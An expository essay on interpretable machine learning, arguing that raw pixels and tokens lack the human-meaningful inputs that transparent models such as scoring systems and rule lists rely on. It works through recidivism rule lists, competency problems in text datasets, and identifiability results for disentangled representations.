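# Why pixels and tokens lack the human-meaningful primitives that transparent models need

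## Transparent models and the inputs they assume

A transparent model is a predictive model whose whole calculation a person can follow, from inputs to prediction. Doctors use such models to estimate a patient's risk of stroke, courts to set bail or consider parole, and lenders to rate borrowers. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) write that these models are widely used because people can easily work out the prediction with simple arithmetic, see how changing the inputs would alter it, and override it in an informed way.

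Transparent models are easy to understand partly because of their inputs. Every model works on some basic input unit, its primitive, which may be a column in a table, a pixel or a word. In the models that doctors and courts use, the primitive is a column such as age or number of prior arrests, and the reader knows what it means before seeing the model. A photograph or a page of text has no such columns. It is still possible to write a short formula over a few pixels, but its shortness no longer helps the reader much.

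### Three forms of transparent model

A scoring system gives a small whole number of points to each of a few facts, and the user adds up the points. CHADS2, a stroke score drawn up by a panel of experts, gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a short-lived blockage of blood to the brain). A conversion table turns the total into a risk of stroke, from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for all six. A 78-year-old with diabetes and none of the other conditions scores two points, which corresponds to a risk of 4.0%.

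Points can also be negative. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), reproduces a screening table for sleep apnoea that gives 4 points for an age of 60 or more, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 should be tested. A woman of 62 with a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, which is below the threshold. If she develops high blood pressure, her score rises to 4 and she should be tested. She could do this sum in her head, which would be harder if the points were 53.2, 41.1 and −61.8.

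The general form behind such tables is the sparse linear model. It computes a score

$$s = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the value of input $j$, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a fixed starting value. "Sparse" means that nearly all the weights are zero, so that only a handful of inputs count. Where the user wants a probability, the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. A scoring system is a sparse linear model whose weights are small integers.

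People have long chosen those integers by hand or by rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model, but algorithms can now search for them directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a search that picks each weight from the integers between −10 and 10 to minimise the average logistic loss plus λ times the number of non-zero weights. Logistic loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened, and λ is the penalty for each line in the table. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) used an algorithm of this kind on criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The resulting table for reoffending within two years has three lines, each worth one point: an age of 31 or under at the current charge, four or more earlier misdemeanour charges,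 and any charge in the last three years.

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then conditions. The reader starts at the top, stops at the first condition that is true, and takes the prediction that goes with it. If none is true, a default at the bottom applies. Rudin's example predicts whether a person will face arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict arrest.
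2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found this rule list, though it reads like a rule of thumb. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm, which searches the possible lists that can be made from a set of candidate conditions and proves that no other list does better on the training data, after a small penalty for each extra rule. The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County who had received a score from COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool, in 2013 or 2014. "Arrest" here means a new criminal charge within two years of that score.

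On people outside the training data, four-line lists of this kind were right 66.5% of the time, and COMPAS, a secret formula with more than 130 inputs, was right 66.0% of the time. That gap is much smaller than the variation between test runs. Neither figure is high, since 46% of the people did face a new charge and always predicting "no arrest" would therefore be right about 54% of the time.

### One person and one rule list

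Daniel, an invented example, is 22 and has two prior offences. Line 1 does not apply because he is over 20, but line 2 does, so the model predicts arrest. That is the whole calculation, and Daniel or his lawyer can use it in several ways.

They can check it. His date of birth is on his identity papers and his offences are in the court file, and confirming either requires no knowledge of the model. They can also dispute it. If one of the two offences belongs to another man of the same name, Daniel has only one prior offence, lines 2 and 3 both fail, and the prediction becomes no arrest. Such mistakes matter in practice. Rudin, Barnett and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides that shares the survey's title, cite Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. Rudin observes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half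 of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. If the 130 entries are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs.

They can also tell how a change in Daniel's details would affect the prediction. If he turns 24 with the same record, line 2 no longer applies and the prediction flips. Two further offences would put him under line 3 at any age. His sex makes no difference now, though it would have at 20. These statements describe only the model's output. Angelino and colleagues stress that their lists are only predictive, so the lists don't imply that turning 24 causes anyone to stop offending.

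A reader can object to the rule itself as well as to the facts. Line 1 predicts arrest for every 18-year-old man with a clean record, which a reader can find unjust without knowing any statistics. The age bands are also less firm than they look. Angelino and colleagues trained the algorithm ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time. The typical list, from seven of the runs, had a second age band that ended at 22, but in the other three an extra rule extended it to 25. Those lists would give opposite predictions for a 23-year-old man with two prior offences. Because the bands are in years, a judge can see exactly who is close to a cutoff.

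Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that a reader cannot interpret a rule in an ordered list separately from the rules above it. This is a minor difficulty in Daniel's list, because the first three lines all lead to the same prediction, but it would be greater in a long list with mixed predictions.

### What an input has to be

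If the columns were replaced with inputs labelled V17, V203 and V88, the four-line list would be just as short and easy to execute. Daniel could follow every step but would have nothing to check or dispute.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three notions of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it converges to a single solution. The list over V17 and V203 is simulatable but not decomposable. Lipton writes that decomposability "requires that inputs themselves be individually interpretable", which excludes some models with anonymous or highly engineered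 features. A broad survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), repeats this requirement, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three notions.

Lipton does not, however, give a test for when an input is individually interpretable. Daniel's case suggests one, and it serves as the working definition from here on:

A primitive is human-meaningful if it refers to the same thing in every example and a person can judge its value without the model.

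A reader can learn a rule once and apply it to the next person because each input means the same thing in every case. If "prior offences" meant convictions in one row and parking tickets in another, line 3 would have no fixed meaning. People can also check and dispute an input because they can judge it without the software, as Daniel's lawyer can by counting the offences.

Being human-meaningful is a matter of degree. The definition requires more than an English name, and some table columns meet it poorly. In a scoring system that the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928 to predict parole violations, a man could receive points for being a "ne'er do well". Angelino and colleagues discuss a more recent points table, by Goel and colleagues, for deciding whether to search a pedestrian for a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for sights and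 sounds of criminal activity. Everyone understands these words, but two officers may well disagree about whether the same jacket shows a suspicious bulge, so the recorded value depends as much on the officer as on the jacket.

Human-meaningful primitives are necessary for the kind of reading that Daniel's lawyer did, but they do not guarantee it, because they only make the inputs clear. The weight on a clear column can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also has columns for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Clear inputs also do not make a large model readable. Lipton denies that linear models, rules or trees are interpretable by nature, since a long enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

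When inputs have meaning to people, they can also use their own knowledge to design the model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) builds integer scoring systems that require predicted risk to rise with adverse indicators and fall as a prisoner responds to rehabilitation, so that the scores change as prison staff expect. Such a constraint can be applied only to inputs that the staff have expectations about.

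People usually have to interpret and rework raw data to produce columns of this quality. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the data included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Performance improved more when the team interpreted the results and reprocessed the data, and the most accurate predictors were sparse models that used meaningful features developed during that work.

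### Pixels, tokens and n-grams

Raw input is data as a device or a writer recorded it, before anyone has turned it into named features. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is usually three numbers, for the red, green and blue light at one position. A small picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers.

Text can be split into units in several ways. A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "not good" is a 2-gram. A bag of words records how often each word or n-gram occurs in a text but not their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same bag of single words.

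Guidotti and colleagues suggest that images and texts are perhaps easier for the human brain to understand than tables. But an algorithm needs them as vectors, or long rows of numbers, and people find them harder to interpret in that form. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that the standard transparent models do not apply directly to such data.

Pixels meet the working definition's requirement of independent judgement, since anyone with an image editor can look up the brightness of the pixel at row 90, column 40. But a fixed position in the frame doesn't correspond to anything fixed in the world. That pixel may fall on a sparrow's throat in one photograph, on a twig in the next, and on the sky in a third. Words usually have a more consistent meaning. A person can see whether "refund" occurs in a complaint, and it means much the same thing in most complaints. However, "bank" can mean different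 things, "not" reverses the force of "good", and a token that is only a fragment of a word may have no meaning that a reader could state.

Lipton viewed raw data more favorably. Comparing linear models with deep neural networks, he wrote that the networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which are at least intuitively meaningful, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match their performance. He cites an example from clinical time series, where a raw input may be a measurement that any doctor knows. A pixel is meaningful in the sense that everybody understands what it records, but a rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is dark, predict sparrow" offers no reason that a birdwatcher could accept or reject.

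### Tabular data, raw data and neural networks

Rudin and colleagues describe two extremes of data in their account of the field. Tabular data has variables that are each meaningful, such as age, sex or number of past strokes. Raw data includes images, sound files and text, "where each pixel, bit, or word is not useful on its own". In their guide for matching models to data, they assign rule lists and scoring systems to reasonably clean tables, and disentangled neural networks (trained to keep different concepts apart internally) to raw inputs.

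The separation conflates whether a feature is predictive with whether people can understand it. "Useful on its own" is about prediction, and the guide likewise defines a tabular feature as one that is a meaningful predictor by itself. Rudin and colleagues instead separate the two types by meaning in their lecture slides, where tabular features are interpretable and raw ones are "individually uninterpretable". Shoe size is easy to understand but useless for predicting most things, while an anonymous customer code might predict well and mean nothing to anyone. The two tests mostly agree for pixels but need not for words. Words are the weakest part of the classification, since a single word such as "terrible" is both understandable and a fair clue to the tone of a review.

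According to the survey, sparsity, or using a small number of inputs, is usually part of what makes a model interpretable for tabular data, but generally not for natural images. It illustrates this with a rhetorical question about whether an image classifier would count as interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Rudin had already written that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". The survey holds that the definition of interpretability changes for raw data, so that a visual task may call for visual explanations, and that interpretable neural networks then suffice, without loss of accuracy.

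To see what this asks of a reader, one needs a rough picture of a neural network. It is a chain of layers. Each layer forms many weighted sums of the numbers that reach it, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. For the present purpose it helps to divide the chain in two:

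$$z = h(x), \qquad y = g(z)$$

The encoder $h$ turns the raw input $x$ into features $z$, and the label predictor $g$ turns those features into the answer $y$. The label predictor can be as simple as we like. If it computes $s = b + \sum_j w_j z_j$ with few non-zero weights, it has the same form as the sparse linear model above. A person can then follow the label predictor completely, but the encoder is still a long chain of sums that nobody can follow.

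Rudin and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree. They call a model fully interpretable when people can understand all its calculations, as with a sparse decision tree or a sparse linear model, and partially interpretable when people can understand only some of the calculations, or only the predictions. They prefer full interpretability for most tabular problems. For images, they recommend networks that compare parts of a picture with remembered examples or keep concepts separate internally, so that people can understand intermediate steps visually. "Without loss" therefore refers to accuracy, and the claim holds for partial rather than full interpretability. The networks the survey cites to support it are for computer vision. The case for text is less advanced, and the lecture slides list language processing among the open challenges.

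How much we lose by changing the standard depends on the features $z_j$. Suppose one of them is named "yellow throat" in a model that identifies birds. A birdwatcher can judge the throat's colour from the photograph without the model. But the formula multiplies the feature's weight by the encoder's number, which might also respond to the background, the season or the species itself. Only experiment can show whether that number varies only with the throat from one picture to the next.

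## Formal arguments about pixels, words and learned features

Finding out what a particular encoder has learned requires an experiment, but some limits hold for every model of a given form, and a proof can establish them without data. The proofs are short, and most of the disagreement is about their assumptions, which only partly fit real photographs and text.

### Four cells in a ring

In a simple example, each picture has four cells in a ring, so cell 4 is next to cell 1. Two cells are bright, with a value of 1, and two are dark, with a value of 0, which gives six possible pictures. In class A the bright cells are neighbours, and in class B they are opposite each other.

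| Cells 1 to 4 | Class | Sum of products of neighbours | Score with weights 0, 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 0 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 0 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 1 | B | 0 | 2 |

Each cell is bright in half of the class A pictures and in half of the class B pictures. The average score of a linear model is therefore

$$b + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4)$$

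in both classes, whatever the weights. A model that separated the classes would score every picture of one class above some cutoff and every picture of the other class below it, and the two averages would then differ. Since they are always equal, no linear model separates the classes. The sum of products $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 + x_4x_1$ does so easily, because it counts the pairs of bright neighbours.

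This is the smallest case of a task from *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020). Each picture is a ring of $d$ pixels, two of them white, and the model has to tell whether the white pixels touch or have one black pixel between them. Each pixel is white in a fraction $2/d$ of the pictures in both classes, so its average value is again the same in both, and using a larger picture does not help.

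A linear model with the weights in the last column and a cutoff of one half can still classify five of the six small-ring pictures correctly. Its rule is "answer A if cell 2 or cell 4 is bright", which is short and easy to follow but has nothing to do with whether the bright cells touch. Ordinary training would not find this rule. Logistic regression, which minimises the same logistic loss as Rudin's scoring systems, gives every cell a weight of zero here, because no cell is bright more often in one class than in the other.

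Real photographs are less extreme. In a collection of beaches and forests, the pixels near the top would be brighter on average in the beach pictures, and a linear model could use that. How accurately it could classify the pictures from such cues has to be measured. Fawzi, Davies and Frossard (2014) note in *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding* that many datasets cannot be separated linearly, and that a popular remedy is to map the inputs nonlinearly into new features before fitting a linear classifier, which is again a division into encoder and label predictor.

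Adding products of pixels to the model does not make it readable either. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 99,904 pairs of pixels that touch horizontally or vertically, and about 1.26 billion pairs in all. A term such as "pixels 4,017 and 4,018 are both bright" means no more to a birdwatcher than a term about one pixel. The sum over the ring is readable only because it gives every pair the same weight, which makes it a count that does not depend on position. Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, similarly apply one small pattern detector at every position.

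### One fixed shuffle of the pixels

Suppose someone shuffles the pixels in every training and test picture, using the same random reordering each time. A linear classifier can move each weight along with its pixel, which leaves every score unchanged. The shuffle therefore doesn't change the best accuracy that a linear classifier can reach.

Its accuracy in practice is also the same, averaged over training runs, as long as the training method treats all columns alike. For this to hold, according to Li and colleagues, the starting weights must be drawn independently from one distribution, and any penalty on the weights must not depend on position. The common training algorithms Adam and AdaGrad then give the same result on shuffled data, apart from chance differences. A method that pushed neighbouring pixels towards similar weights would break the symmetry, because it would depend on which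 pixels are neighbours.

The argument applies not only to linear models but also to fully connected networks of any depth, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one on original and shuffled pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). The table shows the share of test pictures each network classified correctly.

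| Pictures | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Clothes | 91.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| Objects and animals | 59.3% | 59.3% | 88.9% | 57.3% |

The shuffle lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on the objects and animals by more than 31 percentage points, leaving it slightly worse than the fully connected network. The fully connected network kept its overall accuracy, although its accuracy fell by 6.9 points on birds and rose by 4 points on frogs. The symmetry applies to the outcome of training on average, so two individual runs can still produce networks that classify the same bird image differently.

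Reordering the columns of a table doesn't affect a linear model's performance, and a person can still read the table because each column keeps its name. "Age" still means age when it moves from the second column to the ninth. Pixels have no such names, and nearly everything a person sees in a photograph depends on which pixels lie next to which. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way therefore makes the pictures look like noise to a person, but a linear classifier performs as well as before because it doesn't use the pixels' spatial arrangement.

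A model can benefit from the arrangement of pixels without having it built in. Vision transformers, which use the same type of network as current language models, usually cut a picture into square patches. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) instead fed in every pixel separately and gave each position a code that started as random numbers. Nothing in the network's design indicated which pixels were neighbours, so it had to learn from the data how positions relate to one another. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, their small model was right 86.4% of the time, against 83.7% for the same model with patches of two by two pixels. The single-pixel version also did better at estimating depth in indoor scenes, a task that depends heavily on spatial layout.

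A linear classifier cannot do the same, as the ring shows. Its score has no term for a relation between two pixels, so it could not use even perfect knowledge of which cells are neighbours.

A network that has to discover which pixels are neighbours needs more examples. In the ring task of Li and colleagues, any training method that treats all columns alike needs at least $d/10$ examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter, where $d$ is the number of pixels in the ring. A small convolutional network needs at most $\log_2(1/\delta) + 2$ examples to make no errors, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. For a ring of 1,000 pixels and a 1% chance of failure, the first needs at least 100 examples and the second at most 9. The task is artificial, and the gap may not be as large for photographs.

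### Words and competency problems

Words have meanings that pixels lack, but a word can be perfectly clear and still reveal nothing about the right answer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that this is how every task of language understanding ought to be. They record a text as a row of ones and zeros, where $x_i = 1$ means that word $i$ occurs, and let $y$ be one of two labels. A competency problem is a task in which

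$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every word } i.$$

Knowing that any one word occurs leaves both labels equally likely, and all the information is in how the words combine. The four-cell ring meets this condition if classes A and B are equally common, since a bright cell 3 does not favour either class. As with the ring, transparent models can't use the single words if the two labels are equally common. Logistic regression gives every word a weight of zero, and a scoring system built on single words would have no entries.

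The argument for the condition is that context can override any word. "Amazing" may follow "not", or the writer may be sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" occurs more often in positive than in negative real film reviews, and that a system meant only to sort reviews accurately should use this correlation. They still call it spurious because it reflects how often people choose certain phrases and does not measure whether a machine understands them. Their condition is thus a standard for tests of understanding. It does not describe ordinary text or imply that word-based classifiers perform badly.

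If a task did satisfy the condition, the people who collect the data could still spoil it. Gardner and colleagues model this with a simple form of bias. A person draws an example at random. If it contains the word "amazing" and has a negative label, the person throws it away with probability $r$ and draws again. Start with 200 draws that contain "amazing", of which 100 are positive and 100 negative, and let $r = 0.5$. The person keeps all 100 positive examples and about 50 of the negative ones, so the positive share among the examples kept is 100/150, or two thirds. In general, the person keeps one half of the draws as positives and $(1-r)/2$ as negatives, which gives

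$$p(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The share is 0.5 without bias and rises to 1 when the person rejects every negative example. The replacement draws come in the same proportions, so they do not change the share. More data from the same source only brings the estimate closer to the biased value.

The same model leads to a test for single words. Suppose that a word occurs $n$ times and that a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences carry a certain label. Without bias, the expected share is $p_0$. The statistic

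$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

measures how many standard errors lie between the two. With $p_0 = 0.5$ and an observed share of two thirds, $z$ is 1.3 for a word that occurs 15 times, which could easily be chance, and 12.9 for one that occurs 1,500 times.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The three labels are equally common, so $p_0$ is one third. Testing all 28,000 words in the vocabulary would produce some false alarms by chance, so they set a strict threshold that corresponds to a $z$ of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then stands out only if about 57% of its occurrences share a label, and the required share falls to about 36% for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

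A very large number of words passed the threshold. "Nobody" was an extreme case, with nearly all its occurrences under a single label. Earlier studies had found such words by looking for those most concentrated under one label. The new test also identified common words that were only slightly associated with a label, such as "for" and "to", which had the highest scores for the neutral label, and "there", which had the highest for the label "follows".

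Such leanings affect trained models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, instead of sentences, to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neutral". One-word inputs are unnatural, as they point out, so the figures may not carry over to words inside full sentences.

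Dataset makers can weaken these correlations by editing texts and relabelling them. Gardner and colleagues show, under strong independence assumptions, that this works if the edits change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits that involved a typical word changed the answer 43% of the time, and almost no word in the edited questions still correlated noticeably with the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the word correlations stayed about as strong as before. How strongly a single word correlates with the label therefore depends partly on how people built the dataset.

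The same paper gives an exception to the claim that all such correlations are spurious. In "we ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to the verb "ate", while in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to the noun "spaghetti". Gardner and colleagues tested whether the verb and preposition alone predict which word the phrase belongs to. "Have" and "of" predict it almost perfectly, but the paper does not count this as an artifact, because English grammar hardly ever lets a phrase with "of" attach to "have". Distinguishing this case from the "nobody" case took knowledge of English, because their statistics look alike.

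### Pizza, negation and domain knowledge

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes that kind of knowledge central to his reply. He constructs a toy language in which each restaurant review has three parts: a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and a description, as in "the pizza was delicious". The verb and the description alone determine whether the review is positive.

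Suppose these reviewers prefer pizza to sushi. Of all reviews, 40% praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. Then 80% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive, so the word correlates strongly with the label. But the label is invariant to the word, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any review leaves its sentiment unchanged.

The opposite can happen as well. Take four sentences that are equally common:

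- The pizza was delicious. (positive)
- The pizza wasn't disappointing. (positive)
- The pizza wasn't delicious. (negative)
- The pizza was disappointing. (negative)

In this toy language, "delicious", "disappointing", "was" and "wasn't" each occur in one positive and one negative sentence. None of these words correlates with the label, so the language passes the test of Gardner and colleagues. Yet the label is as sensitive to single words as it could be, because changing any one word in a sentence to its opposite reverses the label.

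The sentences also pose the same problem as the ring, with words in place of cells. The two positive sentences together contain the same words as the two negative ones, so every linear score over single words has the same average in both classes and cannot separate them. Adding 2-grams removes the problem. "Wasn't delicious" plays the same role as the product of two neighbouring cells in the ring, but any reader can understand it. This is the main formal reason to treat classifiers over words and short phrases as a partial exception, though benchmarks are needed to show how far the exception extends. A 2-gram would still miss a negation that is far from the word it reverses, as in "I would not for a moment call this delicious".

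Eisenstein concludes that correlation alone cannot separate harmful clues from harmless ones. Even in his small language, all the words are uninformative only if praise is balanced across foods and negation appears in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. A larger grammar would add further conditions. In real text, practically every word therefore correlates with the label to some extent, even if no one is biased.

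Someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations matter. A reviewer might well dislike pizza, but is unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Word frequencies tend to change from one setting to another, while word meanings are fairly stable, so a model that relies on "pizza" to identify positive reviews is more likely to fail in a new setting than one that relies on "amazing". In Eisenstein's example, replacing one actor's name with another's in a film review should not change the review's sentiment, even though some actors do appear in better films.

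His argument also has limits. It rests on an invented grammar, and he doubts that anyone can write a full causal model of real language. Neither criterion distinguishes "wasn't" from "delicious", although only "delicious" is a word about quality. He also notes that the view of Gardner and colleagues is more convincing for small units of text, such as bytes or pieces of words, than for whole phrases. Tokens are often pieces of words, so this point applies to them.

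The need for domain knowledge is a reason to use words in a transparent model. A film critic can look through a list of weighted words, strike out an actor's name and keep "tedious", but nobody could edit a list of weighted pixels this way.

### Two descriptions of the same pictures

If pixels are poor primitives, an encoder network might learn better ones from a large collection of unlabelled pictures. The hope is that a few factors, such as an object's size, position and colour, generate the pictures, and that the encoder can recover them. The learned features would then be disentangled, meaning that each would follow a single factor, so a change in the object's size would alter only one feature. A sparse label predictor over such features would come close to a scoring system over table columns.

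Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled pictures alone cannot guarantee this. A simple case shows why. Imagine a program that draws discs from two factors, size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$. The factors are independent, and each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

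$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Plotted as points, the discs form a round cloud, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Turning it by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians, but each mixes size and brightness. A high $u_1$ means a large, dim disc, and a high $u_2$ means a large, bright one. If a disc grows by one unit at constant brightness, both rise by about 0.71.

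A second program could sample $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, convert them back into size and brightness, and draw the disc. It would produce the same pictures as the first program, with the same frequencies, so no one could tell from the pictures alone which program made them, even with an unlimited supply. An encoder that recovers size and brightness is disentangled with respect to the first program but thoroughly mixed with respect to the second.

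The proof extends this to two or more independent factors, whatever their distributions. It converts each factor into a percentile and each percentile into a standard Gaussian value, applies one of infinitely many rotations or reflections that mix all the values, and then reverses the conversions. The new factors have the same distribution as the originals, but each new factor depends on every original one.

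This affects how readable the label predictor is. The rule "size is above 1.5" has one term if the encoder supplies size. If it supplies $u_1$ and $u_2$, the same rule becomes $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt 2 > 1.5$, with two terms, neither of which a person would naturally name. With ten factors, it would have ten terms. The predictions are the same in each case, so comparing accuracy would not show which encoder was used.

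Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that learning without labels can work in practice, since real pictures may have a structure that leads a particular kind of network to the factors people care about. Their theorem implies that any success comes from a match between the pictures and the network, not from the pictures alone. The theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect something similar to hold for dependent ones.

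Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, mostly of simple synthetic images. The choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and settings together accounted for 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers at the start of training. A lucky random start with poor settings often beat an unlucky one with good settings. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they report that they found no way to tell good runs from bad ones without supervision, since measures that need no labels, such as how faithfully a model reconstructed its pictures, were not reliable guides. Someone may therefore obtain a disentangled encoder by luck and be unable to recognise it.

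### Labels and assumptions that remove the ambiguity

A little extra information can be enough. Suppose the discs come in pairs, with the same size but different brightness within each pair. Size is constant within a pair while $u_1$ and $u_2$ both change, which rules out the rotated description. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves a general result of this kind for pairs of pictures that share some factors. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) provide a framework for determining which factors a given form of supervision is enough to identify. They study labels for some factors, pairs that match in a factor, and pairs in which one picture ranks higher on a factor.

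Other methods use the conditions under which the data arose. If half the discs came from a dim room, where brightness varied less, their cloud would be an ellipse instead of a circle, and its axes would reveal the original factors. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) reviews methods that rely on such differences between time segments or other recorded conditions. For Gaussian factors, these methods need more than twice as many conditions as factors, so at least five for the discs' two factors.

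Wu's own theorem does not need the recorded conditions. It assumes that the factors form several Gaussian clusters, and that the function from factors to pictures consists of flat pieces joined or set side by side, as in many common networks. Under some further conditions, the pictures then determine the factors up to a single linear change and a shift. A 45-degree rotation is such a linear change, so this result alone does not distinguish size from a blend of size and brightness. To rule this out, Wu also assumes that the factors are independent within each cluster, which leaves only their order, scale and starting point undetermined.

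Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that a small change in one factor alters the picture in a direction perpendicular to the change that any other factor causes. They also limit how the factors may interact. If the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, unlabelled data are then enough to identify them. This is better described as one of the added assumptions that Locatello and colleagues had called for, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that learning such factors without labels is impossible. It does not cover the example of the discs, which has two Gaussian factors. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) replaces statistical independence with independence in how the factors act on the data, and shows that groups of factors can be identified even when different factor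 values can produce the same picture. Sparse autoencoders, which work on the internal activity of a network, rely on a different assumption, that only a few features are active at a time.

Factors that satisfy such conditions may not mean anything to a person. Simon and colleagues discuss the position of a ball on a field, which can be described by its distances along two sides or by its distance and angle from a fixed point. They prefer the description in which every combination of values can occur. On a rectangular field, that description uses the distances along the sides. On a bend of a running track, the same criterion would select distance and angle. But a football coach might describe a shot by its distance and angle from the goal, whatever the shape of the field.

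Even where the proofs fully apply, they identify the factors only up to reordering and rescaling. The encoder outputs feature 1 and feature 2, and a person still has to look at examples, decide that feature 2 represents brightness, and check that it still does in new pictures.

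## Image experiments with pixels, patches and prototypes

Unlike the ring of four cells, real photographs contain cues that a linear model can use. In experiments, models are much more accurate when they use larger primitives than pixels, such as small patches of the picture or learned parts like a bird's head. These primitives also give a person more to look at, but a deep network has to compute their values.

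### Linear classifiers on raw pixels

Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures made up of 3,072 numbers each. For each of the ten classes, the model computed a weighted sum of these numbers, and it chose the class with the highest sum. It was wrong on 59.7% of the test pictures, compared with 90% for random guessing, so the pixels contained some usable cues, but far too few for a reliable linear classifier.

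Neural networks have since nearly solved this task. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested models from a decade of research. The best model correctly classified 98.4% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and 95.5% of 2,000 new pictures they gathered by the same procedure. Even the strongest approach from before convolutional networks, which used random features of the pixels, reached 85.6% on the original test.

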